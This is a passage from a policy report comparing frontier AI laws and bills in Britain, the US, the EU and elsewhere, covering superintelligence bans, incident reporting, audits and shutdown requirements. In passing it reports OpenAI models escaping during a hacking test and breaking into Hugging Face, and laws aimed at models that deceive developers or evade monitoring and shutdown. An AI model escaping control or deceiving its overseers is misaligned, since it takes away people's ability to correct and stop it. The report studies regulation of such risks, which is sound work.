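American pressure is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven. The Trump administration opposes international controls on AI, and Britain depends on American companies to let its institute test their models, so it has a reason to avoid offending them even if nobody threatens it. But British caution about legislating began under Sunak, before Trump returned to office. Canada also signed two declarations that the United States did not, though signing a declaration carries far less risk than fining American companies.

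Emulation has had a clearer effect on institutions than on laws. Britain set up its safety institute in 2023, and Canada and Australia later created their own. An institute is much easier to copy than a statute, because a government can fund one without asking Parliament to impose duties on anybody. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an agreement to work on compatible security standards, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. If the institutes agree on standards, a later law in either country could refer to those standards instead of borrowing text from the EU or California.

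## Can a campaign group carry the same bill into several parliaments?

In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced what appear to be the first bills written mainly to ban artificial superintelligence. The non-profit campaign group ControlAI worked on both. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. The bills have a similar outline but differ in much of what they would do.

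### Who wrote which bill?

ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, was online by May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, so its ideas did not come from that incident. Sobel, who introduced the bill, seems to have changed little. His definition of superintelligence, as quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, differs from ControlAI's draft by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities".

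ControlAI had a smaller part in the American bill, which it only advised on, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), an attack on the bill in a conservative outlet, repeats a journalist's claim that the bill was "drafted in London". But RedState's proof is a sentence from TIME magazine that describes ControlAI only as having "consulted on" it.

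The contents also suggest that Sanders and Casar did not simply adopt ControlAI's text. The group had its own American draft. Its founder, Miotti, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group shared this draft with congressional offices in both parties. The draft would ban superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar would also pause all advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules.

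The pause resembles Sanders' earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), which proposed in March 2026 to stop the construction of data centres until Congress had passed a law to protect the public from AI. The American definition of superintelligence also has a domestic precedent in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 risk evaluation bill, which defined the term partly by "superhuman cognitive performance", according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket.

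Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, five days before Sobel presented the British one, so he was not responding to anything Parliament had done. Sobel's bill could not have come from Washington either, because ControlAI had written it months earlier. The two bills are linked by ControlAI, which worked on both, so this is not diffusion between governments as Simmons and colleagues define it.

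### A similar outline in different words

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can cause serious damage to Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. A system could qualify without being cleverer than people in general.

A system can meet the American definition in either of two ways. According to Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. This criterion is close to ControlAI's idea. The Act also covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a criterion with no British counterpart.

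The sponsors apparently narrowed that second test before they introduced the bill, so that an AI system that only equalled people would no longer count. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes one that surpasses people in most fields.

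ControlAI's definition and the one in the sponsors' summary have no five-word sequence in common, so a researcher relying on text matching would probably not have connected the two bills.

The best textual clue is the word "precursor", which both bills use for warning signs on the way to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the American bill lists six precursor traits, and Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* names several of them. Both bills include automated AI research, hacking and weapons development. People who study AI risk commonly worry about these, so the overlap suggests but does not prove that ControlAI supplied the list.

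| Subject | ControlAI's British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors | Computing power; skill at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology; automated AI research | Six traits, including automating AI research, evading shutdown, hacking and helping to design weapons |
| Banned outright | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence, or any system with even one listed trait |
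| Pause on other AI | None | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until the new department is staffed and has written its rules |
| Regulator | Home Secretary | New cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines | Dissolution and loss of its assets |
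| International agreement | Home Secretary must seek a worldwide ban | US policy to pursue agreements, backed by measures such as export controls |

The British draft is less mild on precursors than it looks. It mainly requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions that developers must take, but it also treats any activity designed to materially improve one of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence that carries up to life in prison. It is no defence that the work was meant to do good. A London laboratory that deliberately made a model better at hacking to test a bank's defences could therefore be breaking the law. This is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that a ban would not be about "AI in general".

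The drafters adapted the punishments to their own countries. The £18 million and 10% figures match the maximum fine in Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year sentence to existing American penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. ControlAI also drew on arms control, since its draft would let officials carry out "challenge inspections", a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

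The choice of regulator has less to do with the two legal systems. Congress could give the work to an existing department, as the FRONTIER Act would with Commerce, so creating a new department is a political choice. The pause threshold is also unusual for an American bill. It equals the EU's figure and is a tenth of the figure in the state laws, though this alone does not show that the sponsors took it from Europe.

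Even with a national ban, somebody could build superintelligence in another country. The British offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so they would not stop a laboratory in California. ControlAI would address this by requiring the Home Secretary to pursue a treaty, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year. The United States has more leverage because it can also restrict technology exports.

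ControlAI's draft contains a mistake that could help researchers trace future copies. It sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) requires the Home Secretary to review the government's own risk assessment. A bill in another parliament that repeated this mistake would almost certainly have come from the same text.

### How ControlAI recruited legislators

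ControlAI briefs politicians one at a time and asks each of them to take a public position. In an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in evidence-based charity, lgonza and a colleague measured how well this worked in Britain by counting signatures on a ControlAI statement up to 5 May 2026.

The group started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three staff working on Parliament. Sixteen months later, after more than 160 meetings, it had 125 signatories: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. More than 10,000 emails from the public produced only an estimated five to ten signatures.

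The statement asks for much less than Sobel's bill. It calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but it does not call for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, later called for a ban in a September letter asking Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

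Some of ControlAI's prominent allies also have broader aims. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean investment in British AI, official recognition of the threat, and guardrails (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). The figure of 125 is therefore a better measure of concern about superintelligence than of support for prohibition.

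The evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest. Monthly rates calculated from the evaluation's figures show that the ranking depends on who is counted.

| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Signatories per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | 5.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 |
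| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 66 | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 |

The Big Ask recruited MPs faster than ControlAI, although it asked for a smaller commitment: MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion. The People's Pledge recruited about seven MPs a month, while ControlAI recruited roughly three, and a similar number of peers. ControlAI's efficiency is more impressive than its speed. The People's Pledge had well-connected organisers, a sympathetic press and an issue that most voters already supported, and the Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament.

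Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the evaluation and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed this conflict of interest. Much of their data also came from ControlAI. The evaluation concludes that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Its evidence cannot support this conclusion, because it shows how quickly politicians signed a statement but not whether their signatures changed any policy or made anyone safer.

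ControlAI recruited many legislators but did not win over the government, perhaps because it had little contact with ministers. According to the evaluation's figures, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group concentrated on backbenchers, who can introduce a bill or table an amendment, such as the shutdown proposal it helped draft, but cannot get a bill through the Commons against the government's wishes.

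ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the evaluation credits those meetings with several hearings on superintelligence and a new campaign to prohibit it. In the United States, with slightly more than one full-time employee, the group briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 other offices. It also works in Germany. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI says it is helping legislators in other countries introduce similar bans, but the evaluation mentions no such bill in Canada or Germany. Sobel described his own bill as the first in any G7 parliament.

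### Model bills and the people who pay for them

Outside groups wrote bills for legislators long before AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include state legislators and companies, drafts model bills for the states. It has an advantage over ControlAI because American states share a language and have similar legal systems, so a member can introduce a template with few changes. The druggists' association that wrote Arkansas's fair trade law had the same advantage. Even so, Pham and colleagues found few close copies of ALEC's AI template.

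ControlAI could not reuse its British text in this way, because terms such as "Secretary of State" and "the armed forces of the Crown" would not work in an American statute. A Canadian or Australian version would need less rewriting, so those parliaments are better places than Congress to look for close copies.

RedState's main complaint is about money. It points out that ControlAI has the support of Jaan Tallinn, an investor who led an early funding round at Anthropic and, according to RedState, sits on its board as an observer. Financial self-interest is a poor explanation for his support, since the American bill could outlaw Anthropic's products and dissolve the company. A more reasonable worry is that donors can buy a cause more access to legislators than ordinary voters have. That worry also applies to AI companies, which had far more meetings with British ministers than ControlAI did.

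### Can a bill matter without passing?

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written by lawyers, points out that private members' bills are often meant to raise awareness and press the government to act. Sanders had a similar aim. Six weeks before the midterm elections, he told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

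Some later events fit this account. The September letter asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement against superintelligence, and in November he proposed the Manchester Compact. But he could also draw on the AI Security Institute's warning and a parliamentary committee's report. The compact also would not ban anything. ControlAI may have helped to make the subject a higher priority for him without persuading him of its solution.

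In the United States, Casar based a narrower bill on this one. Reason reports that he proposed the "skinny bill" in November to target recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. Representative Yassamin Ansari, another sponsor, said a pause and a ban should top the Democrats' agenda from their first day in the majority. Public opinion may have encouraged them more than the bill did. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres heavily influenced their choice of candidate.

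Both bills define what they would ban, although one opponent, Raus (2026), argues in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no technical, scientific or legal definition exists. Applying the definitions is the harder problem, because nobody can safely test whether an AI system could defeat an army. The lists of precursors are a sensible response, since researchers can test whether a system can hack or automate research, but they extend the ban to much less powerful AI.

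Reason argues that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The first trait the bill lists is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and its sponsors said in September that current models could automate research and hack into computers. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The British draft is clearer on this point because it exempts AI research in which a person has specified or approved each important stage in advance.

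According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to alter a model instead of destroying it. That could work for a narrow skill, but it would be much harder to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming and science in general.

Other critics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but object to a country acting alone. RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro of ITIF, who expects China to continue if the United States stops. Gary Marcus, who has testified to the Senate about AI, thought parts of the bill defensible but called a permanent, unilateral ban too broad. According to Global News, Sanders agrees that the two countries would have to cooperate and compares this to Cold War nuclear arms control. But President Trump told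 the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". ControlAI's draft is open to the same objection about acting alone, since it would take effect three months after becoming law even if no other country had agreed to a ban.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Commons had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech but does not guarantee a later debate. If MPs do not reach such a bill on the day, a single objection stops it from advancing. It is unclear whether they debated Sobel's bill, and there seems to have been no news coverage of a vote.

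The American versions were still in committee and are due to lapse in January, so Casar could easily replace the broad ban with his narrower one.

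## Which provisions travel, and which are dropped?

Legislators who borrow from another government's frontier AI bill usually keep some provisions, rewrite others and drop the rest, so two laws can define harm the same way but punish violations very differently. SB 1047 comes first in the table because the later American bills reused, softened or dropped most of its main provisions.

| Provision | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York (2026 text) | SB 315, Illinois | FRONTIER Act, US House (bill) | EU AI Act and Code | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
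|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; some cheaper fine-tuned models | Over 10^26; main duties also need revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Over 10^26; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission | At least 10^26, plus two other conditions |
| Harm definition | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or similarly grave harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same scale as SB 53 | Harm to health, safety, rights or society; no minimum | No minimum figure |
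| Published safety framework | Yes, redacted | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, with minimum contents set by officials | Full copy to the AI Office; a summary can be enough for the public | Results go to the ministry |
| Risk assessment | Required before release | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | As the framework provides, within official minimums | Required directly | Required directly |
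| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 24 hours, in non-binding guidelines |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | None | Yes | None | Through a separate EU directive | None in Article 32 |
| Third-party audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly; also a licensed assessor for the largest developers | Outside testing, with exceptions | None in Article 32 |
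| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None | No duty to build one; government may suspend a model | No duty | No duty; ministry may suspend a service |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost; 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

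The four American texts after SB 1047 all shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in immediate danger.

Summaries of these laws can mislead. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists help with a weapon and mass casualties as separate catastrophic risks. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), combines them in a single test, under which the model must contribute to harm on the required scale and do so in one of the listed ways. The bills also contain small errors. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act prints its threshold as "10✖26", which, read as multiplication, is 260 operations and would cover practically every AI model ever trained. The sponsors clearly meant 10^26, the figure in their section-by-section summary.

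### Safety frameworks spread, but not intact

Legislators copy the duty to publish a safety framework more readily than any other. California's and New York's legislative findings help explain why. Both state, in nearly the same words, that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclose enough. The laws require every large developer to do what the leading ones were already doing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

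The state laws require risk assessment only indirectly. A developer must describe how it assesses a model's risks, follow that description and publish a summary of the results. The EU and Korean laws require the assessment itself, regardless of what the company has promised.

Legislatures also drop parts of the framework duty as it spreads. California and New York list ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer applies protections once it has found a risk. The House bill lists nine and has no separate item on applying protections, but a later item still refers to "such mitigation". The drafters probably cut the item from a longer list and missed the reference to it. Korea kept the duty to assess and manage risk but not the duty to publish, so outsiders there cannot easily compare developers' promises.

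Industry practice is a low standard to write into law. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. SaferAI separately rated the maturity of companies' risk management, and the best company scored 34%. A law that requires companies to publish frameworks may reveal these weaknesses without correcting them.

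### Reporting deadlines matter less than what counts as an incident

Later bills restored the 72-hour deadline that California had dropped, but most provisions that California softened stayed soft. Familiarity may have helped bring the deadline back, since MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* noted that RAISE's timeline and procedure resembled those for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

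The EU Code sets its deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for lesser harm to health or for harm to rights, property or the environment. Three invented incidents show how the rules differ, assuming that each involves a covered model and that nobody is in continuing danger.

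| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to disrupt a power grid, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries | No report | No report | No report | 2 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 72 hours | 5 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 10 days |

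CSIS writes that the EU gives developers more time to report incidents than most American bills do. For an incident involving a death, this is true of New York's law but not of California's. The EU also requires reports of some events that neither state requires developers to report. New York shortened California's deadline but copied its definition of an incident, under which stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they cause death or injury.

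The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI models escaped and broke into the site, is a good test of that definition. The escape would have been reportable under the House bill. If the models had been large enough for the state laws to cover, the escape still would not have been a reportable loss of control under California's or New York's rules, because it caused no known death or injury. Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking abilities, so lawyers could have argued over whether that clause applied.

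A definition borrowed from another field can also stay vague for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report.

Officials in California and New York can designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as their state's own, and a developer that meets it then satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York added a condition that the developer send the state a copy of each report. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, so outsiders will mostly learn about incidents from anonymised annual summaries, due from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

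### Whistleblower rules are cheap but easy to lose

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects a small group of employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

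A covered employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and brief their directors every quarter. Illinois went further on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

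CSIS describes whistleblower protections as highly effective and cheap, and calls their removal from RAISE a missed opportunity. Their removal matters more in New York because the state also dropped audits. The Act gives developers only three days to report an incident, but if a developer hides one, the Act doesn't require an audit that could uncover it or protect an employee who reveals it.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists these protections in the House sponsors' June 2026 draft. The sponsors may have dropped them for procedural reasons. They split the draft so that fewer committees would be involved, and employment rules could have brought in another. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the sponsors had turned against the protections.

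In Europe, the Code contains little about whistleblowers because a separate EU directive already protects them quite strictly. Comparing only the AI rules would therefore give the misleading impression that the subject is a lower priority in Europe than in California.

### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, and an outside expert can test the model itself, but both checks are often given the same name. Illinois's SB 315 requires the audit. The EU Code requires outside testing, but a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if the developer cannot find qualified experts. CSIS treats both as third-party evaluation and suggests that some American state legislators are willing to go further than EU policymakers. That comparison is uncertain because a company could pass the Illinois audit without any outsider testing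 its model.

Accounts also differ on when New York dropped its audit requirement. CSIS describes the requirement as part of the initial version of RAISE. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly audit among the duties in the law Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. The New York State Senate text that replaced the Act in March 2026 contains no audit requirement.

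One likely reason audits survived in Illinois is that California's and New York's laws already required frameworks, so an audit mostly added a check on promises that companies had to make anyway. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information but does not let officials decide which investments are good. Illinois legislators were also probably freer to displease AI developers than legislators in California, where much of the industry is based. A late start date does not explain the difference, because California legislators removed audits that would have begun even later, in 2030.

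The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessor has precedents in state law. CSIS reports that the sponsors' June draft drew on a model of independent verification that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. A federal bill can therefore combine provisions from different kinds of state law, and researchers who looked only at frontier AI laws would miss one of this bill's sources.

CSIS worries that legal duties on evaluators could discourage small research groups from doing evaluations. The House drafters responded to a related problem by protecting licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An assessor could still lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception gives assessors a reason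 to record the problems they find in writing.

### Penalties fell, and may rise again

The three enacted state laws set much lower penalties than SB 1047. They cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, while SB 1047 based penalties on a percentage of what the model cost to train.

The House bill keeps the $1 million penalty but applies it to each day of a continuing violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, the same as SB 1047's maximum for a repeat violation on a $100 million model. Legislators can thus multiply the effect of a copied figure by changing how officials count violations.

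### Why did shutdown requirements come back?

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a covered model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

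None of the enacted state laws includes the requirement. In 2026 politicians revived it in several forms.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Developers would build in a full shutdown | Vetoed |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House, July 2026 | Developers would keep the means to stop a model; the Department of Homeland Security could order its use | Not enacted |
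| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend a model | In committee |
| British amendments, 2026 | A minister could order data centres or AI systems to shut down | Government opposed them |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Developers promise ways to shut down models under their control | Signed, but voluntary |

One change was that legislators could now cite a real escape, the Hugging Face breach. It made the danger much harder for critics to dismiss as speculative than it had been in 2024.

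But the breach does not fully explain the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, which take up about 16 of the bill's 74 pages and include hearings, deadlines and rules for court review. The text is dated 22 July, the same week that news of the breach broke, so the drafters had probably started the section earlier. The sponsors may also have wanted to control the power that the administration had improvised in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models.

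The British proposal may be older than the breach as well. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Alex Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The bill began in the Commons, so Sobel's amendment probably came before the similar ones in the House of Lords. The campaign group could have had a proposal ready when the breach drew attention to the subject.

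ControlAI also hoped the amendment would be the first to define superintelligence in law. The amendment defined it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The group's own bill to ban superintelligence defines it differently, so ControlAI has offered Parliament two definitions.

The British amendment also changed the design of SB 1047, which relied on the developer to shut a model down. It would act on the data centre where the model runs, so officials could stop a downloaded copy in Britain without help from the company that trained it. They could not stop a copy running abroad, and shutting down a data centre might also cut off hospitals or banks that use it. The Paris Call covers only models under a developer's control, which leaves downloaded copies running.

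The idea has returned to legislatures' agendas, but no national legislature has enacted a duty on developers to build a shutdown capability.

### Does a provision survive because it is cheap, familiar or easy to fit into existing law?

Cost to companies explains much of which provisions survive. A company that already has a framework can publish it for very little, while shutdown systems and restrictions on release could delay a valuable product. The clearest evidence against this explanation is that New York removed whistleblower protection, which costs a law-abiding company little. Illinois legislators also kept audits, even though these will require money and staff time every year.

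Existing practice is also a strong candidate explanation, because two legislatures cited it in their findings as background to the framework duty. But companies that signed the Seoul commitments had also pledged not to deploy a model whose risks they considered unacceptable, and in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. New York's legislators tried to make this kind of restraint compulsory but had to drop the requirement. Companies evidently prefer to keep some commitments voluntary. CSIS points out that no authority could have made Anthropic withhold Mythos, and that another company might have released it.

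A provision can also spread even if it isn't based on existing industry practice. New York requires large developers to register and, if they are privately held, to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more. The House bill repeats both percentages and the five-year period. Leading developers had no established practice of filing such lists with an AI regulator. New York probably included the requirement because it put its financial regulator in charge of the law. The House drafters copied the details even though their regulator would be in the Commerce Department.

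Fit with existing law helps explain the 72-hour deadline, and it made California's whistleblower chapter easier to write because the state already had a general statute and a hotline. But California rejected the familiar 72 hours and chose 15 days, which counts against this explanation. The explanation is also hard to test, because existing law can be a reason either to include a provision or to leave it out. California added a special chapter to its general whistleblower law, while the EU relied on its directive and added little. Fit with existing law is therefore of little use in predicting which provisions a legislature will adopt.

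Provisions also survive more easily when the developer keeps the final decision about its model, a pattern that fits more of the evidence. A framework lets the company set its own limits, and an Illinois auditor checks only whether it respected them. A ban on unsafe releases would let a court or an official overrule the company's judgement, and a mandatory shutdown system would make it easier for a government to do so. CSIS similarly observes that state bills have moved away from substantive obligations and towards disclosure. New York's whistleblower protections are an exception, because they would have left every release decision with the company and were still cut. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be a much larger exception if Congress enacted it.

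CSIS offers another explanation, a "lock-in effect". After California passed the milder SB 53, that law became a benchmark, and RAISE and the Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. The effect was limited in Illinois, where legislators accepted the benchmark for definitions and frameworks but built on it by adding audits that California had rejected.

### Proposals that nobody has copied yet

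California state senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. None of the seven laws and bills in the table contains a spending requirement.

Requiring developers to spend a share of their research budget on safety would also cost far more than publishing a framework. For example, if the share were 10%, a company with a research budget of $2 billion would have to spend $200 million a year on safety, which is 200 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. A company already spending that much would pay little extra, so the added cost would depend on current safety spending, which developers seldom disclose in enough detail to compare.

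Safety research would be difficult to define because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, can both reduce accidents and make the product more useful. A company could meet its target by relabelling research it had already planned, and an outside verifier would need a clear definition to challenge this. Tax authorities already ask companies to classify research spending when they claim tax credits, so legislators would have some precedent for the accounting, but not for deciding what counts as safety.

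Other provisions have not spread. No enacted state frontier law has revived SB 1047's requirement that companies renting out computing power check their customers, and EU negotiators never considered such a duty. No American state has given officials the EU's power to designate a smaller model as dangerous. CSIS recommends that states reconsider designation, partly because it would let them cover an unusually capable small model without regulating every cheap one. Designation would also let officials decide which companies the law covers, a power California's legislators have already declined once to give them.

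## How do countries weigh frontier rules against AI innovation and use?

Governments usually describe AI law as a balance between protecting people and helping the economy. Japan's Cabinet Office said the country passed its 2025 AI law because Japan was lagging behind in AI and many citizens were concerned about the technology. In mid-2026, EU governments approved a simpler version of the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calling it a step towards a more competitive Europe that still protected fundamental values.

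Governments use "innovation" for three different aims, and a frontier law that covers only a few very large developers affects each aim differently. The assumption that every safety duty reduces a country's innovation therefore fits these laws poorly.

| Aim | Whose decisions matter | Effect of a rule limited to the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting frontier developers | A handful of companies choosing where to put laboratories and staff | Direct cost, but moving abroad avoids it only if the rule spares foreign models |
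| Building a domestic AI industry | Founders and investors in smaller companies, many of which build on other firms' models | No duties below the threshold; possible harm if a developer withholds a model or charges more for it |
| Getting AI used across the economy | Employers, hospitals, public bodies and their customers | No duties; the effect depends on whether good models stay available and people trust them |

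The Canadian debate mixed these aims. Daniel Debow warned that new rules could stifle adoption. He had a point about broad laws like AIDA, which covered systems used in sensitive settings, but a law like SB 53 would impose no duties on a Canadian bank or clinic. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI had trained models above SB 53's compute threshold.

A government's goals of rapid AI adoption and a domestic AI industry can also conflict. Cheap foreign models help businesses adopt AI quickly, but they compete with the domestic companies that the government may want to shield.

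### Do frontier rules drive investment away?

The argument that frontier rules drive away investment has three premises: compliance is expensive compared with what a company earns, the company can avoid the expense by going elsewhere, and the country has investment to lose.

AI companies have often claimed that frontier rules slow innovation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta argued that SB 1047 would hinder it, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI later told Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". The companies expected to bear the costs of these rules, and they gave no measurements to support their predictions.

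Independent estimates are not much better. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* puts the possible burden of AI legislation at billions of dollars across the economy, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, it asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours that two sets of rules would require, one of them California's new privacy provisions. The economy-wide figure is little help in estimating the cost of a law that covers a few developers.

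For those developers, much of the work is writing and checking documents. The law firm ZwillGen expects SB 53 to make large developers combine their existing safety policies into a single framework and follow it rigorously. If this took 20 people, each costing $300,000 a year, the annual cost would be $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.06% for one with $10 billion.

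Delay could cost far more. For a hypothetical model that would earn $10 billion a year, a rule that held back release by one month would postpone about $830 million in revenue. This may be why developers resist limits on release more than duties to publish.

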